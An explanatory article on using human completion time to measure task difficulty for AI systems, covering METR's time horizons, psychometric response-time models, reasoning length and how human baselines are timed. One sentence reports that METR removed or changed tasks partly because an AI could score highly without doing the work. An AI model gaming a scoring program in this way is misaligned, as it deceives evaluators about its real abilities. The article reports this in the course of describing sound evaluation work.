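# Human completion time as a measure of task difficulty for AI systems

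## What it means to measure difficulty in human time

Human completion time is how long a skilled person takes to finish a task successfully. Researchers who test AI systems use it to measure task difficulty. They record or estimate how long each task in a collection takes people, run an AI system on the same tasks, and look for the length at which the system starts to fail. The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the human completion time at which a statistical fit predicts that an AI system will succeed half the time. METR, a non-profit research organisation, introduced it in March 2025. The horizons of successive AI models have risen so steeply that the *New York Times* compared the curve to Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip (recounted in Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

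### Why AI tasks need a common scale

The usual test of an AI system is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored by the share the system gets right. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein described what normally happens to a benchmark. AI models do badly on it at first, developers improve them, and eventually the scores approach 100% and stop being informative. Measuring further progress requires a harder benchmark, and the two sets of scores have no common unit. If a model from 2019 gets 60% on grammar questions and a model from 2025 gets 60% on graduate physics, the equal scores don't show how much the two models differ in ability.

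Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the time horizon, note that some benchmark makers keep only the problems that the best AI models of the day get wrong. This selection makes the comparison worse, because a low score on such a benchmark is partly a result of how the problems were chosen.

One remedy is to estimate difficulty from the AI results themselves. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, takes a table of who answered which questions correctly and estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker together. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this method to AI models across many benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the resulting units are harder to interpret than human time. Almost everyone understands what two hours of skilled work is,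 but a gain of ten points means little to someone who does not already know the index.

Time is one of several possible human measures of difficulty. Rein's interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested ratings from 1 to 10, years of education, and the share of people who succeed. Rein replied that ordinary benchmarks already cover the expertise a problem demands, and that failures are hard to interpret because a person may give up from boredom or may never have used the one tool the task requires. A success is firmer evidence, since it shows that someone can do the task in the time they took. Rein also acknowledged that METR had not tried every alternative.

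### Training on easy problems, testing on hard ones

Researchers who study how AI models learn also need a difficulty scale. Much training relies on people to label answers as right or wrong, and people label some problems poorly. In sufficiently specialised areas of physics, even PhD holders and PhD students can err on as many as 40% of questions that have an objective answer, according to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024). One possible solution is to train only on easy questions, where the labels are good, and hope that the skill carries over to hard ones. Success on hard problems after such training is called easy-to-hard generalization.

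Hase and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of training on hard examples a model can get from easy ones. They gave the same hard test to three versions of a model: one given no training examples, one given easy examples and one given hard examples. If the three scored 50%, 58% and 60%, hard examples would have raised the score by ten points and easy examples by eight, so easy examples would have recovered 80% of the benefit. On school and university questions, the recovered share was usually between 70% and 100%.

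The larger purpose is to supervise AI on work that people cannot label reliably. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan in which AI agents (systems that act on their own through software tools) take over research into making more advanced AI safe. Such research depends on judgements with no clear test of correctness, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and people make systematic errors on many of these judgements. Bowkis and colleagues see two main routes to agents that do this work well. Developers can improve the supervision, perhaps by breaking a judgement into parts that people can check, or they can train agents on related tasks that people supervise well and rely on generalization for the rest. Nobody can directly measure whether that generalization happened, because doing so requires the answers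 that people lack. Experiments therefore substitute hard problems that researchers have the answers to but keep out of training.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) concerns hard tasks for which human supervision may not be available at all. The similarly named idea of weak-to-strong generalization concerns hard tasks for which supervision is available but unreliable. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) simulated this by training a stronger model on labels from a weaker one.

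Researchers studying easy-to-hard generalization must first define which problems are easy, and they can do this in many ways. Hase and colleagues list several meanings of hardness: only specialists can solve the problem, people take longer over it, people feel less sure of their answer, or equally expert people disagree. They then worked with seven measures, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps, but did not use measured time.

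Differences in how difficulty is measured may explain some of the disagreement over whether easy or hard training data works better. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, describe five earlier studies with conflicting conclusions. One found that easy training data did almost as well as hard data on hard problems, while another found that the hardest examples worked best. Kordi and colleagues suspect that reliance on human judgements of difficulty is one cause. They instead ranked questions by the results of thousands of AI models, and found that training helped most on questions similar in difficulty to the training data and less as the gap widened.

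A study of easy-to-hard generalization that measures difficulty by human completion time tests whether a model trained only on tasks that people finish quickly can succeed on tasks that take them a long time. Success is evidence of easy-to-hard generalization only to the extent that longer tasks are harder. Long tasks are also not always hard for people to supervise. Every task in METR's collection, including those that take people a full working day, comes with a program that scores the result.

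### Seconds, hours and weeks

Two tasks from Kwa and colleagues illustrate the scale. In a 3-second task, the person sees four file names, "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md", and picks out the shell script (a file of commands for the computer to run). In a 56-minute task, the person gets example files in two data formats, works out the rules that turn one into the other, and writes a program to do the conversion. The longest tasks in the collection take about 30 hours, so an example of a week's work has to come from elsewhere. An experienced engineer might take 40 working hours to move a company's booking system to a new database without losing any records, but that figure is a guess, and guesses become more common as tasks get longer.

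The week-long job takes 48,000 times as long as the 3-second one. On a one-metre linear scale from zero to the week-long job, the 56-minute task would sit about 2 centimetres from the start and the 3-second task would be indistinguishable from zero. Researchers therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 minute to 2 is as long as the step from 10 hours to 20. On a one-metre logarithmic scale from 3 seconds to 40 hours, the 56-minute task sits at about 65 centimetres.

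The data also favour a logarithmic scale. People's times on the same task differ by multiples, so a slow worker may take three times as long as a fast one whether the task is short or long. The success rate of AI models also falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. But using this scale further assumes that equal multiples of time are equal steps in difficulty, which is not true everywhere. On METR's tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier for AI systems than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

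### From recorded time to AI difficulty

Researchers want to measure AI difficulty, meaning how hard a task is for AI systems, which they infer from how often the systems succeed at it. Using human completion time as a measure of AI difficulty requires two assumptions. The recorded time has to reflect what the task demands of people, and those demands have to reflect what the task demands of AI.

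The time recorded for a task depends on who does it as well as on the task itself. METR gets most of its times from baselines, which are single timed attempts at a task by a person called a baseliner. In one comparison by Kwa and colleagues, a programmer who maintained a piece of software fixed a fault in it in 5 minutes, while a baseliner new to the code needed 81 minutes for an equally good repair. Both times are valid, but the baseliner's includes learning the code, which the maintainer had already done. METR therefore advises people to read a 2-hour task as one that takes 2 hours for a new hire or freelancer with little or no prior knowledge of the project.

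Some of the recorded time has little to do with the task. Kwa and colleagues reviewed recordings of 50 baselines and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

A subtler problem, which Filan raised on AXRP, is that completion time excludes what people learned before starting the task. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for those who know how, but far fewer people do, and most people would call it the harder problem. Rein answered that METR leaves expertise out on purpose. AI models could already solve olympiad mathematics but still struggled with errands such as booking a flight, and Rein hoped that time without expertise would more closely reflect the number of actions a task requires. On that view, the scale measures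 one component of difficulty, and assessing how an AI system handles rare knowledge or hard ideas requires an additional measure.

Human time is even less reliable as a measure of difficulty for AI, because people and machines may find different things hard. An early online discussion of time-based scales considered two jobs that would each take a person about a month: summarising a 10,000-page book, and doing original research on a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. One commenter expected AI to manage the summary soon but thought language models of the existing kind would never manage the research. If so, two tasks that take people the same time would differ enormously in difficulty for AI. How common such pairs are depends on the type of task. The link between human time and AI success is strong for METR's software tasks and weak for some others, such as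 understanding video.

### Human time and machine time

A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, though it is often misread as the time the AI system takes. A system with a 50% time horizon of 2 hours does not need 2 hours to do the work. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its measurements. Agents often write a program in one attempt, while a person would test and rewrite it, and they have less to look up.

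The time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can run unattended. An agent that spends eight hours failing at a 10-minute task has not shown that it can do an 8-hour task, while another agent might finish an 8-hour task in 40 minutes. METR limits its agents by the amount of text they process. Rein put the limit at around 8 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which Filan estimated to be roughly six Bibles. Rein thought that even on the longer tasks this cost at most a tenth of what a qualified person would charge.

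A long task, in METR's sense, is one whose parts depend on each other, such as tracking down a fault in a complex system where each repair exposes the next problem. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

### Earlier scales

Educators have long tied test scores to something outside the test, and the Lexile scale for reading is a close precedent for measuring difficulty in human time. Stenner (1996), in *Measuring Reading Comprehension with the Lexile Framework*, compared reading tests to temperature measurement in the late seventeenth century, when some 30 scales competed across Europe. A 1985 handbook reviewed 97 reading tests, each with its own scale. Stenner and colleagues devised a formula that predicts a text's difficulty from the length of its sentences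 and the rarity of its words. They set children's first readers at 200 and an encyclopedia at 1200, much as Celsius is fixed by the freezing and boiling points of water. The same scale measures readers. A reader at 1000 should correctly answer 75% of the questions on a text rated 1000, just as an AI system with a 2-hour horizon should succeed at about half of the tasks that take people 2 hours.

The Lexile work also included warnings that apply to human time. Across nine published tests, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured difficulty of the passages (1 would be perfect agreement), but the formula did not fit poetry, recipes or shopping lists. Stenner also stressed that sentence length correlates with difficulty but does not cause it, since an editor can shorten a passage's sentences and make it harder to read. Similarly, a task designer could add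 twenty minutes of form-filling to a task without changing its difficulty for AI.

Rules of thumb that judged AI by how long tasks take people appeared well before anyone tested them systematically. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now*, Ng (2016) told business readers that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes an ordinary person less than a second of thought. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, in separate work on AI forecasting, related the computing power needed to train an AI system to the length of the tasks it would have to master.

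Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) uses human time to define levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Ngo's term "t-AGI" means a system that does better at most kinds of mental work than the majority of specialists do when each of them has only a length of time t for the task. A 1-second AGI recognises objects in pictures, a 1-hour AGI handles exam papers and most tasks in office jobs, and a 1-month AGI writes large software applications and makes new scientific discoveries. Ngo chose to ignore how long the AI itself runs. He estimated that the systems of the day were 1-second AGIs, close to becoming 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from becoming 1-hour AGIs. The argument about the book and the lidar took place in the comments under this post. Ngo agreed there that AI would not master all month-long tasks at once, but he expected it to master them closer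 together in time than one would otherwise suppose.

METR's paper of March 2025 replaced these impressions with measurements. METR assembled a task suite (the set of tasks on which a time horizon is measured) of 170 tasks, mostly in software, and drew on more than 800 baselines totaling 2,529 hours of human work. A 50% time horizon requires success half the time on one suite, a lower standard than Ngo's t-AGI, which has to outdo most experts across most kinds of mental work. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months. The newest models have since reached the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure, and in May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

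## What research on test response times says about time and difficulty

Psychometricians, who study educational and psychological tests, have compared time with difficulty for much longer than AI researchers have. Computerised tests record whether each answer was right and how long the person took. Psychometricians call a test question an item, and they distinguish its difficulty, which shows in how often people get it wrong, from its time intensity, which is how much time it requires. Harder items usually take longer, but the link is often weak, and in one well-known exam the harder items tended to take less time.

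Early test theorists separated time from difficulty by imagining two kinds of test. In 1950 Gulliksen defined a pure speed test as an endless supply of items that everyone can get right, so people differ only in pace. A pure power test has items of varying difficulty and no time limit, so only right answers count. Wim van der Linden argues in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (2009) that every real test is a mixture of the two. People make slips on easy items, and two people with the same score on an untimed test may have taken very different amounts of time.

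In 1937 Thurstone defined a person's ability as the difficulty at which that person has an even chance of success, given unlimited time. The 50% time horizon has the same form but uses human completion time instead of difficulty. How much this substitution matters depends on how closely completion time and difficulty are related.

### Separating the person from the item

A recorded time depends on both the item and the person, since a fast worker on a long item and a slow worker on a short one may each take a minute. Van der Linden separates them in the way that physics separates distance from speed. The time equals the amount of labour in the item divided by the speed of the person. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, which gives the core of the statistical fit in van der Linden's *A lognormal model for response times on test items* (2006):

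ln T = β − τ + random variation

T is the time one person takes on one item, and ln is the natural logarithm. β (beta) is the item's time intensity, and τ (tau) is the person's speed, on a scale where the average person is at 0. The random variation follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1/α. Each item has its own α (alpha), and a high α means that times on the item depend closely on the person's speed. Statisticians call times lognormal when their logarithms follow a bell curve.

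If an item has a time intensity of 4.09, the natural logarithm of 60, a person of average speed typically needs 60 seconds. A person with a speed of 0.69 works twice as fast and typically needs 30. If α is 2, the standard deviation is 0.5, and about two-thirds of the times of average-speed people fall between 36 and 99 seconds. This range extends further above 60 than below it, as it does with real response times. Van der Linden (2005), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, checked the model's fit using 2,000 people's times on 48 items from a US military aptitude test and found it satisfactory even for the worst-fitting item.

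Differences between items can show clearly in response times even when people differ greatly in speed. Van der Linden's 2009 article reports the times of two arbitrarily chosen college students on the same 15 items. One took 347 seconds in total and the other 669, but their times rose and fell together from item to item, with a correlation close to 0.9.

### Two sums of equal difficulty

Van der Linden illustrates the difference between time intensity and difficulty with two sums, 375 + 229 and 375 + 229 + 58 + 79. The second takes longer, but the two should be about equally difficult, because anyone who can add three-digit numbers should have little trouble adding the extra two-digit ones.

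For example, suppose that 5% of people get each sum wrong, and that a person of average speed takes 10 seconds over the short sum and 20 over the long one. The time intensities are then 2.30 and 3.00. If one person solves the short sum in 9 seconds and another solves the long sum in 13, the second person is the faster worker, at about 1.5 times average speed compared with 1.1 for the first. Rating difficulty by time would place the long sum one doubling above the short one, although people get both wrong equally often.

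According to van der Linden, an item's time intensity reflects how much processing it requires, while the difficulty of sums like these depends mainly on the most demanding operation. The equal error rate is expected rather than measured. If each extra addition carried its own risk of error, the longer sum would also be somewhat harder, and that risk would matter much more in a task with hundreds of steps.

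### How closely difficulty and time intensity go together

Van der Linden's 2005 report, published as a journal article in 2007, sets out a two-level framework for measuring the link between time and difficulty. The lower level fits two separate models, an item response model for right and wrong answers and the lognormal model for response times. The upper level describes how difficulty and time intensity vary together across items, and how ability and speed vary together across people. The lower level does not require harder items to take longer, so the data determine whether they do.

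Van der Linden lists the correlations from several real tests:

| Test | Difficulty and time intensity, across items | Ability and speed, across people |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, US military aptitude test | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Dutch as a foreign language | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| US accountants' licensing exam (CPA) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mathematics section of the GMAT, for business schools | −0.33 | −0.25 |

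The squared correlation between time intensity and difficulty gives the share of the variation in difficulty that time intensity accounts for. That share is about 42% on the military arithmetic test and 9% on the accountants' exam. On the GMAT the correlation is negative, so items that take longer tend to be easier.

These correlations would probably be stronger across a wider range of tasks. Items on the accountants' exam took about a minute on average, and correlations tend to be weaker when the data cover a narrow range. METR's tasks cover a much wider range.

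The framework also helps explain a misleading pattern in the military test. More able people spent longer on the test, even though ability and speed were almost unrelated. The test was adaptive, so the computer gave harder items to people who were doing well, and those items took longer. The same can happen when researchers time people on AI tasks. If the strongest baseliners get the longest tasks, they will look slow in a simple comparison of times.

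Van der Linden assumes that each person works at a steady speed throughout the test and that, once that person's speed and ability are known, an unusually long time on one item does not help predict whether the answer is right. Both assumptions held well on the accountants' exam. People were slightly slower at the start, by at most 1.3 seconds on average, and departures from the second assumption shifted times by about half a second.

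### Haste, time limits and guessing

A person can usually work faster by accepting more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and laboratory experiments have confirmed it many times. It applies within one person, so researchers observe it by making the same person speed up or slow down. Comparisons between people can show the opposite. Several studies of real tests found that right answers came faster than wrong ones, partly because some people are both faster and more accurate.

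Every recorded time therefore reflects a choice of pace, which time limits influence. Van der Linden suggests that abler people manage their time better, speeding up when the limit is tight and slowing down when there is time to spare. That would explain why abler people are faster on some tests and slower on others. Under a tight limit, slow people also fail items they would have solved with another minute.

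Some test-takers make little effort, and their rapid guesses can make a hard item look short. The OECD's *Measuring disengagement in the Survey of Adult Skills* used time on task to detect disengaged test-takers in that international survey, and found that disengagement greatly reduces the chance of a right answer. The definition of human completion time counts only successful attempts, which removes most guesses but not the lucky ones. For example, the faster of the two college students spent 5, 3 and 4 seconds on three consecutive items, apparently guessing, and got one of them right.

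How long an item takes someone also depends on how its difficulty compares with that person's ability. In a model Thissen published in 1983, expected time can fall steadily as ability rises above difficulty, so the same item is quick for an expert and slow for a beginner. Researchers on personality questionnaires use a version in which people answer slowest when a statement is close to their own position and fastest when it is far from it in either direction. (Van der Linden's summary gives the reverse pattern, though the formula allows either.) If ability tests behave like the questionnaires, people will be quick on items that are easy for them and also on items so hard that they soon give up. Time would then rise with difficulty only up to the limit of the person's ability.

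### When taking longer goes with success

Whether slower people do better on a task depends on the kind of task. Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014), in *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving*, studied 1,020 adults aged 16 to 65 in the German trial of the same OECD survey. They worked on a computer with no overall time limit, and the analysis covered 49 reading and 18 problem-solving tasks. One reading task asked people to find the latest time children should arrive at a preschool in a list of rules. One problem-solving task asked them to bookmark every site in a set of job search results that required neither registration nor a fee.

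In reading, people who took longer were more often wrong, while in problem solving they were more often right. The effects were −0.61 and +0.56 on a scale that relates the logarithm of time to the odds of success. With natural logarithms, doubling the time corresponds to a drop in the success rate from about 65% to 55% on a typical reading task and a rise from about 33% to 42% on a typical problem-solving task.

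Goldhammer and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much of the work is automatic. Practised readers recognise words and follow sentences without effort, so slowness is a sign of weak skill. Solving an unfamiliar problem takes deliberate steps, and people who hurry skip some of them. Within each type of task, the effect of time was more positive on harder tasks and for less skilled people, which fits this explanation. In reading, the effect was +0.55 for a weak reader on a hard text and −1.90 for a skilled reader on an easy one. Neubauer's 1990 study of reasoning with figures found no overall correlation between time and score, because a negative correlation on the easy items and a positive one on the hard items cancelled out.

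The job-search task shows how total time can mislead. Among 182 people, total time did not predict success, but the computer also logged which pages they had open. People who spent longer on the two pages that met the criteria succeeded more often, and people who spent longer on the list of search results failed more often. Time on the irrelevant pages made no detectable difference.

These results don't prove that slowing down would help anyone, because Goldhammer and colleagues did not control how fast people worked, and motivated people may both take longer and think harder. The results do affect how to average times, though. The average over successful attempts will be shorter than the average over all attempts on routine tasks like these, and longer on demanding tasks.

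### Predicting time and difficulty from the text of an exam

If time intensity and difficulty were nearly the same thing, a method that predicts one from a question's wording should predict the other about equally well. A competition at the 2024 BEA workshop on language technology in education gives a rough test. Yaneva, North and colleagues (2024), in *Findings from the First Shared Task on Automated Prediction of Difficulty*, released 667 retired questions from US medical licensing exams. More than 300 medical students had answered each question under real exam conditions. Difficulty was the share who answered correctly, rescaled, and response time was the average seconds spent on the question, including return visits.

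Seventeen teams trained their systems on 466 of the questions and predicted the values for the other 201. For difficulty, the best team's typical error was 0.299, 4% lower than the 0.311 of a baseline that ignored the text. For response time, the best typical error was 23.9 seconds, 24% lower than the baseline's 31.7. An earlier study with 12,038 questions from the same exams also improved on its baseline for difficulty by only about 5%, so the small number of questions is unlikely to be the main reason for the small improvement on difficulty.

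Yaneva and colleagues suggest that difficulty was hard to predict because the students were all able and motivated. Most of them got most questions right, which left little variation to explain. Response time depends partly on features visible in the text. One team found that length and the presence of medical terms were useful for predicting time, while measures of how well the parts of the text connect were more useful for predicting difficulty. The system that predicted response time best was also one of the simplest, an older language model called BERT that received the question and the right answer.

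Response time and difficulty were still correlated in the training questions, and the team that ranked first at predicting difficulty had trained its system to predict both together. But a long case history takes time to read even when the diagnosis is obvious, and a short question can depend on a fact that few students remember.

### Human response times and the length of AI reasoning

AI models that reason before they answer offer a more direct comparison. The number of tokens in their intermediate steps is a rough measure of how much work they do. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT compared these token counts with human response times. Their preprint, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, covered four kinds of problem, and the version published in 2025 covered seven. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took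 people the least time and models the fewest tokens. The ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, took the most of both.

In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) report the correlation between human time and reasoning length for DeepSeek-R1, one of the AI models. It averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind and was 0.97 across the seven kinds. The higher number is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only seven points, and the kinds of problem differ from one another far more than the problems within each kind do.

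Part of the agreement may come from question length, since a long question takes people longer to read and may also give an AI model more to write about. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a study of inference to the most plausible explanation, item length had a correlation of 0.67 with human response time. The researchers therefore removed the effect of length before comparing people with AI models. The link remained clear for GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model from OpenAI.

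Three published criticisms concern what the reasoning text means. Vankov and colleagues found that changing an AI model's reasoning-effort setting hardly affected its accuracy on five of six tasks, and that the model wrote long passages even for 2 + 2, so the length might be a matter of style. Another critic argued that the text may not reflect the computation that produces the answer. Dujmović argued by analogy that a bird and a car can behave alike in some respects without working the same way. De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation is a robust finding about behaviour and does not depend on people and machines sharing a mechanism.

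Hu and Wang tested the habit-of-style explanation with arithmetic. They compared easier and harder versions of the same kind of sum, for example with or without carrying, or with two numbers or three. In 47 of 48 comparisons the AI models wrote more for the harder version, which a fixed habit would not produce. The match with human times also stayed the same at low, medium and high effort settings, but this is weaker evidence because the setting barely changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic and had only modest effects elsewhere.

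The match also depends on how developers train an AI model. In a related study that Hu and Wang describe, smaller models learned to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones. They reproduced its form, but the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34.

Reasoning length is closer to time intensity than to AI difficulty. An AI model may write 5,000 tokens on one problem and 500 on another and get both right every time. The MIT comparison is evidence that problems that take people longer also take AI models more reasoning, but it does not establish that the models fail more often on them, which a time horizon requires.

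### From test questions to tasks that take hours

Van der Linden's basic equation applies to a day of programming as well as to an arithmetic problem, since the time in both cases depends on the amount of work and the worker's speed. But it is much harder to estimate these separately for programming tasks. The medical exam had over 300 people per question, while METR's tasks averaged about five baselines each. With so few, it can be hard to tell a long task from a slow baseliner, especially since people differ severalfold in speed on software tasks.

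The assumption that each person works at a single speed is also less plausible over several hours, because people tire, take breaks and learn as they go. Their speed depends on the task too. A maintainer who repairs familiar software far faster than a newcomer would probably lose most of that advantage in unfamiliar code.

Mistakes also affect tests and long tasks differently. On most tests, a person who makes a slip never finds out and gets the answer wrong. A programmer can run the program, see it fail and fix it, so many mistakes add minutes instead of causing failure. Human time may therefore capture more of the difficulty of long tasks than of tests, at least when people can check their work as they go.

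The correlations between time and difficulty on exams cannot be applied to AI systems working on long tasks. They are based on how often people fail, and most of the exam items take only a minute or two. A GMAT question that many applicants get wrong may be trivial for an AI model. Researchers have to compare human time with AI difficulty on the long tasks themselves, for example by fitting item response models to AI results.

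## Timing skilled people on the tasks

Exam boards get response times from people who are sitting the exam anyway. Developers who want human completion times for AI tasks have to recruit, pay and time people, and most benchmark developers do not. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks that test AI models on images. Only 49 give a human result for comparison, and only one of those mentions a time limit. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. Readers also need these details to interpret a completion time, because each can make it longer or shorter.

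METR's procedure is a well-documented example. Most of its longer tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which has 189 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) adds a few day-long problems in machine-learning research, and SWAA (software atomic actions) adds single steps that take seconds.

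| | HCAST | RE-Bench | SWAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the March 2025 suite | 97 | 7 | 66 |
| Tasks in the January 2026 suite | 157 | 5 | 66 |
| Task length | 1 minute to 30 hours | 8 hours, fixed in advance | 1 to 30 seconds |
| Baseliners | Outside professionals | Outside professionals | METR staff |
| Baseliner's goal | Reach a target score quickly | Get the best score in 8 hours | Give the right answer |

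### Choosing the tasks

An HCAST task consists of written instructions, some files to start from, and a program that scores the result between 0 and 1. The instructions, the files and the public internet contain everything a competent professional needs. Before using a task, METR made sure that at least one person had completed it.

Self-contained tasks take less time to complete because baseliners have little to learn about the project before they start. In the 50 recordings that Kwa and colleagues reviewed, baseliners still spent over 25% of their time looking up things they had half forgotten, such as how to forward a network port.

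Automatic scoring also restricts the times to work whose quality isn't a matter of judgement, and it tends to make tasks less open-ended. METR mostly avoided tasks in which a single mistake causes failure, partly because failed baselines cost money.

Some faults in a task appear only after people and AI agents have used it. In January 2026 METR removed 15 tasks from its suite and changed 53 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring program had errors, or an AI could get a high score without doing the work. It also revised the human time for 26 of the changed tasks.

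### Choosing the people

To time its tasks, METR looks for people who might do such work in real life. Rein told AXRP that timing random people would not be useful, because they would not be doing this work. *Bounty*, METR's call for new tasks, describes the reference person for programming tasks as a decent engineer who earns $100 to $200 an hour and knows the programming language and the main tools, but not the particular codebase (the code that makes up a piece of software).

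METR's baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Applicants do not need formal credentials. METR judges them on a paid assessment task that takes between 15 minutes and 8 hours, according to its recruitment advertisement, *Contractor Software Engineers*.

A task's measured length depends on who is timed. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners. If METR timed engineers who were twice as fast on every task, all the recorded times would halve, and so would every AI system's time horizon, even though the systems themselves would be unchanged.

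Some tasks require an unusual combination of skills. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on computational biology, recruited people with a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience. They also needed at least one year of work in molecular biology or cloning and two years of Python programming.

### Instructions, tools and AI assistance

HCAST baseliners work in the same computing environment as the AI agents and receive the same instructions. They may use the internet but not AI assistants. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating and discards attempts that used a forbidden tool. ABC-Bench had a similar ban and enforced it with screenshots and by comparing people's submissions with AI-written answers.

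Other studies allow some AI help. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where the task is to build an AI agent for a simulated business client, people could use the coding assistant Claude Code. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, let the human experts use an AI model to write their code but not to design experiments or interpret the results.

An AI assistant shortens the recorded time by doing part of the work, and a better assistant shortens it more. So a task timed with an assistant in 2026 could look easier than the same task timed with one in 2024. Banning assistants avoids this problem, but engineers who now use AI every day may be slower without it than engineers were before such assistants existed.

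### Paying for speed and success

METR paid HCAST baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The advertisement explains how bonuses are calculated at the top rate. Completing a task earns a baseliner $50 for every hour that baseliners take on average, and the fastest successful baseliner earns another $100 per average hour. If a task takes four hours on average, a baseliner who works on it for four hours earns $400 in basic pay, plus $200 for completing it and another $400 for being the fastest to do so.

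Bonuses for speed bring recorded times closer to the shortest time in which a skilled person could do the work. Kwa and colleagues found that the bonus scheme also encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early so that they could move to tasks where they expected to earn more. Those attempts count as failures, and METR leaves failures out of the average, so the remaining times come disproportionately from people for whom the task went well.

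ABC-Bench paid a flat $200 for each finished task. That is $100 an hour for someone who finishes in two hours, but $40 an hour for someone who needs the full five hours the study allowed. Flat pay therefore rewards speed and makes slow, difficult tasks especially unattractive.

### Time limits and the clock

METR paid HCAST baseliners for up to eight hours per task. A limit like this removes the longest times from the record. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives a hypothetical example of two tasks, one that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes them 1 to 100 hours. If only people who finish within eight hours count, the two tasks will have about the same recorded time, although the second typically takes far longer.

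RE-Bench gave baseliners a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. METR set the standard for AI success at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The eight-hour length is therefore a design decision, and the baseliners' skill affects only the score an AI agent has to match. Baseliners could use AI tools, which may have raised that score. On an HCAST task, the same help would have shortened the recorded time.

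The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?* reports that people achieved little in the first two hours of an eight-hour RE-Bench task while they familiarised themselves with it, but then kept making progress. AI agents made progress almost immediately but later tended to get stuck in loops. A two-hour limit would have made the comparison much more favourable to the AI agents.

The clock should run only while people are working. METR's baseliners can take breaks whenever they like, and break time does not count. The usual set-up still adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds to each baseline. That is negligible for an hour-long task but would be longer than a two-second task itself. For SWAA, METR therefore built a web page that starts the timer after the general instructions and stops it when the person answers. Staff completed each multiple-choice task four times and each fill-in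 task three times.

A cheaper method is to reconstruct times from records of ordinary work. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests AI agents on producing documents from web research, took its times from Google Drive's edit history, which logs changes about every three minutes. Such a log may miss the reading and thinking that people do before they start typing.

### From several attempts to one time

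When a baseliner finishes an HCAST task, the scoring program compares the result with the target score. In the original suite, people succeeded in 236 of 249 baselines (95%) on the SWAA tasks and 286 of 558 (51%) on HCAST and RE-Bench combined. They usually failed on the longest tasks.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a 50% time horizon for the baseliners, as they would for an AI system. It was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours. METR considers this figure too low because many people gave up for reasons unrelated to the task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that these human success rates, though imperfect, are a better standard for AI than a fixed 50%, because people also become less reliable as tasks get longer.

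METR then combines the successful times by taking their geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one baseliner finishes a task in 1 hour and another in 4 hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or 2 hours, while the ordinary mean is 2.5 hours. Two hours is the midpoint in terms of ratios, because the first person took half that time and the second took twice that time.

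The geometric mean also limits the influence of one slow person. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the ordinary mean is 2.33 hours and the geometric mean (the cube root of 8) is 2 hours. If the slowest person took 8 hours instead, the ordinary mean would rise by 57% to 3.67 hours, while the geometric mean would rise by 26% to 2.52 hours.

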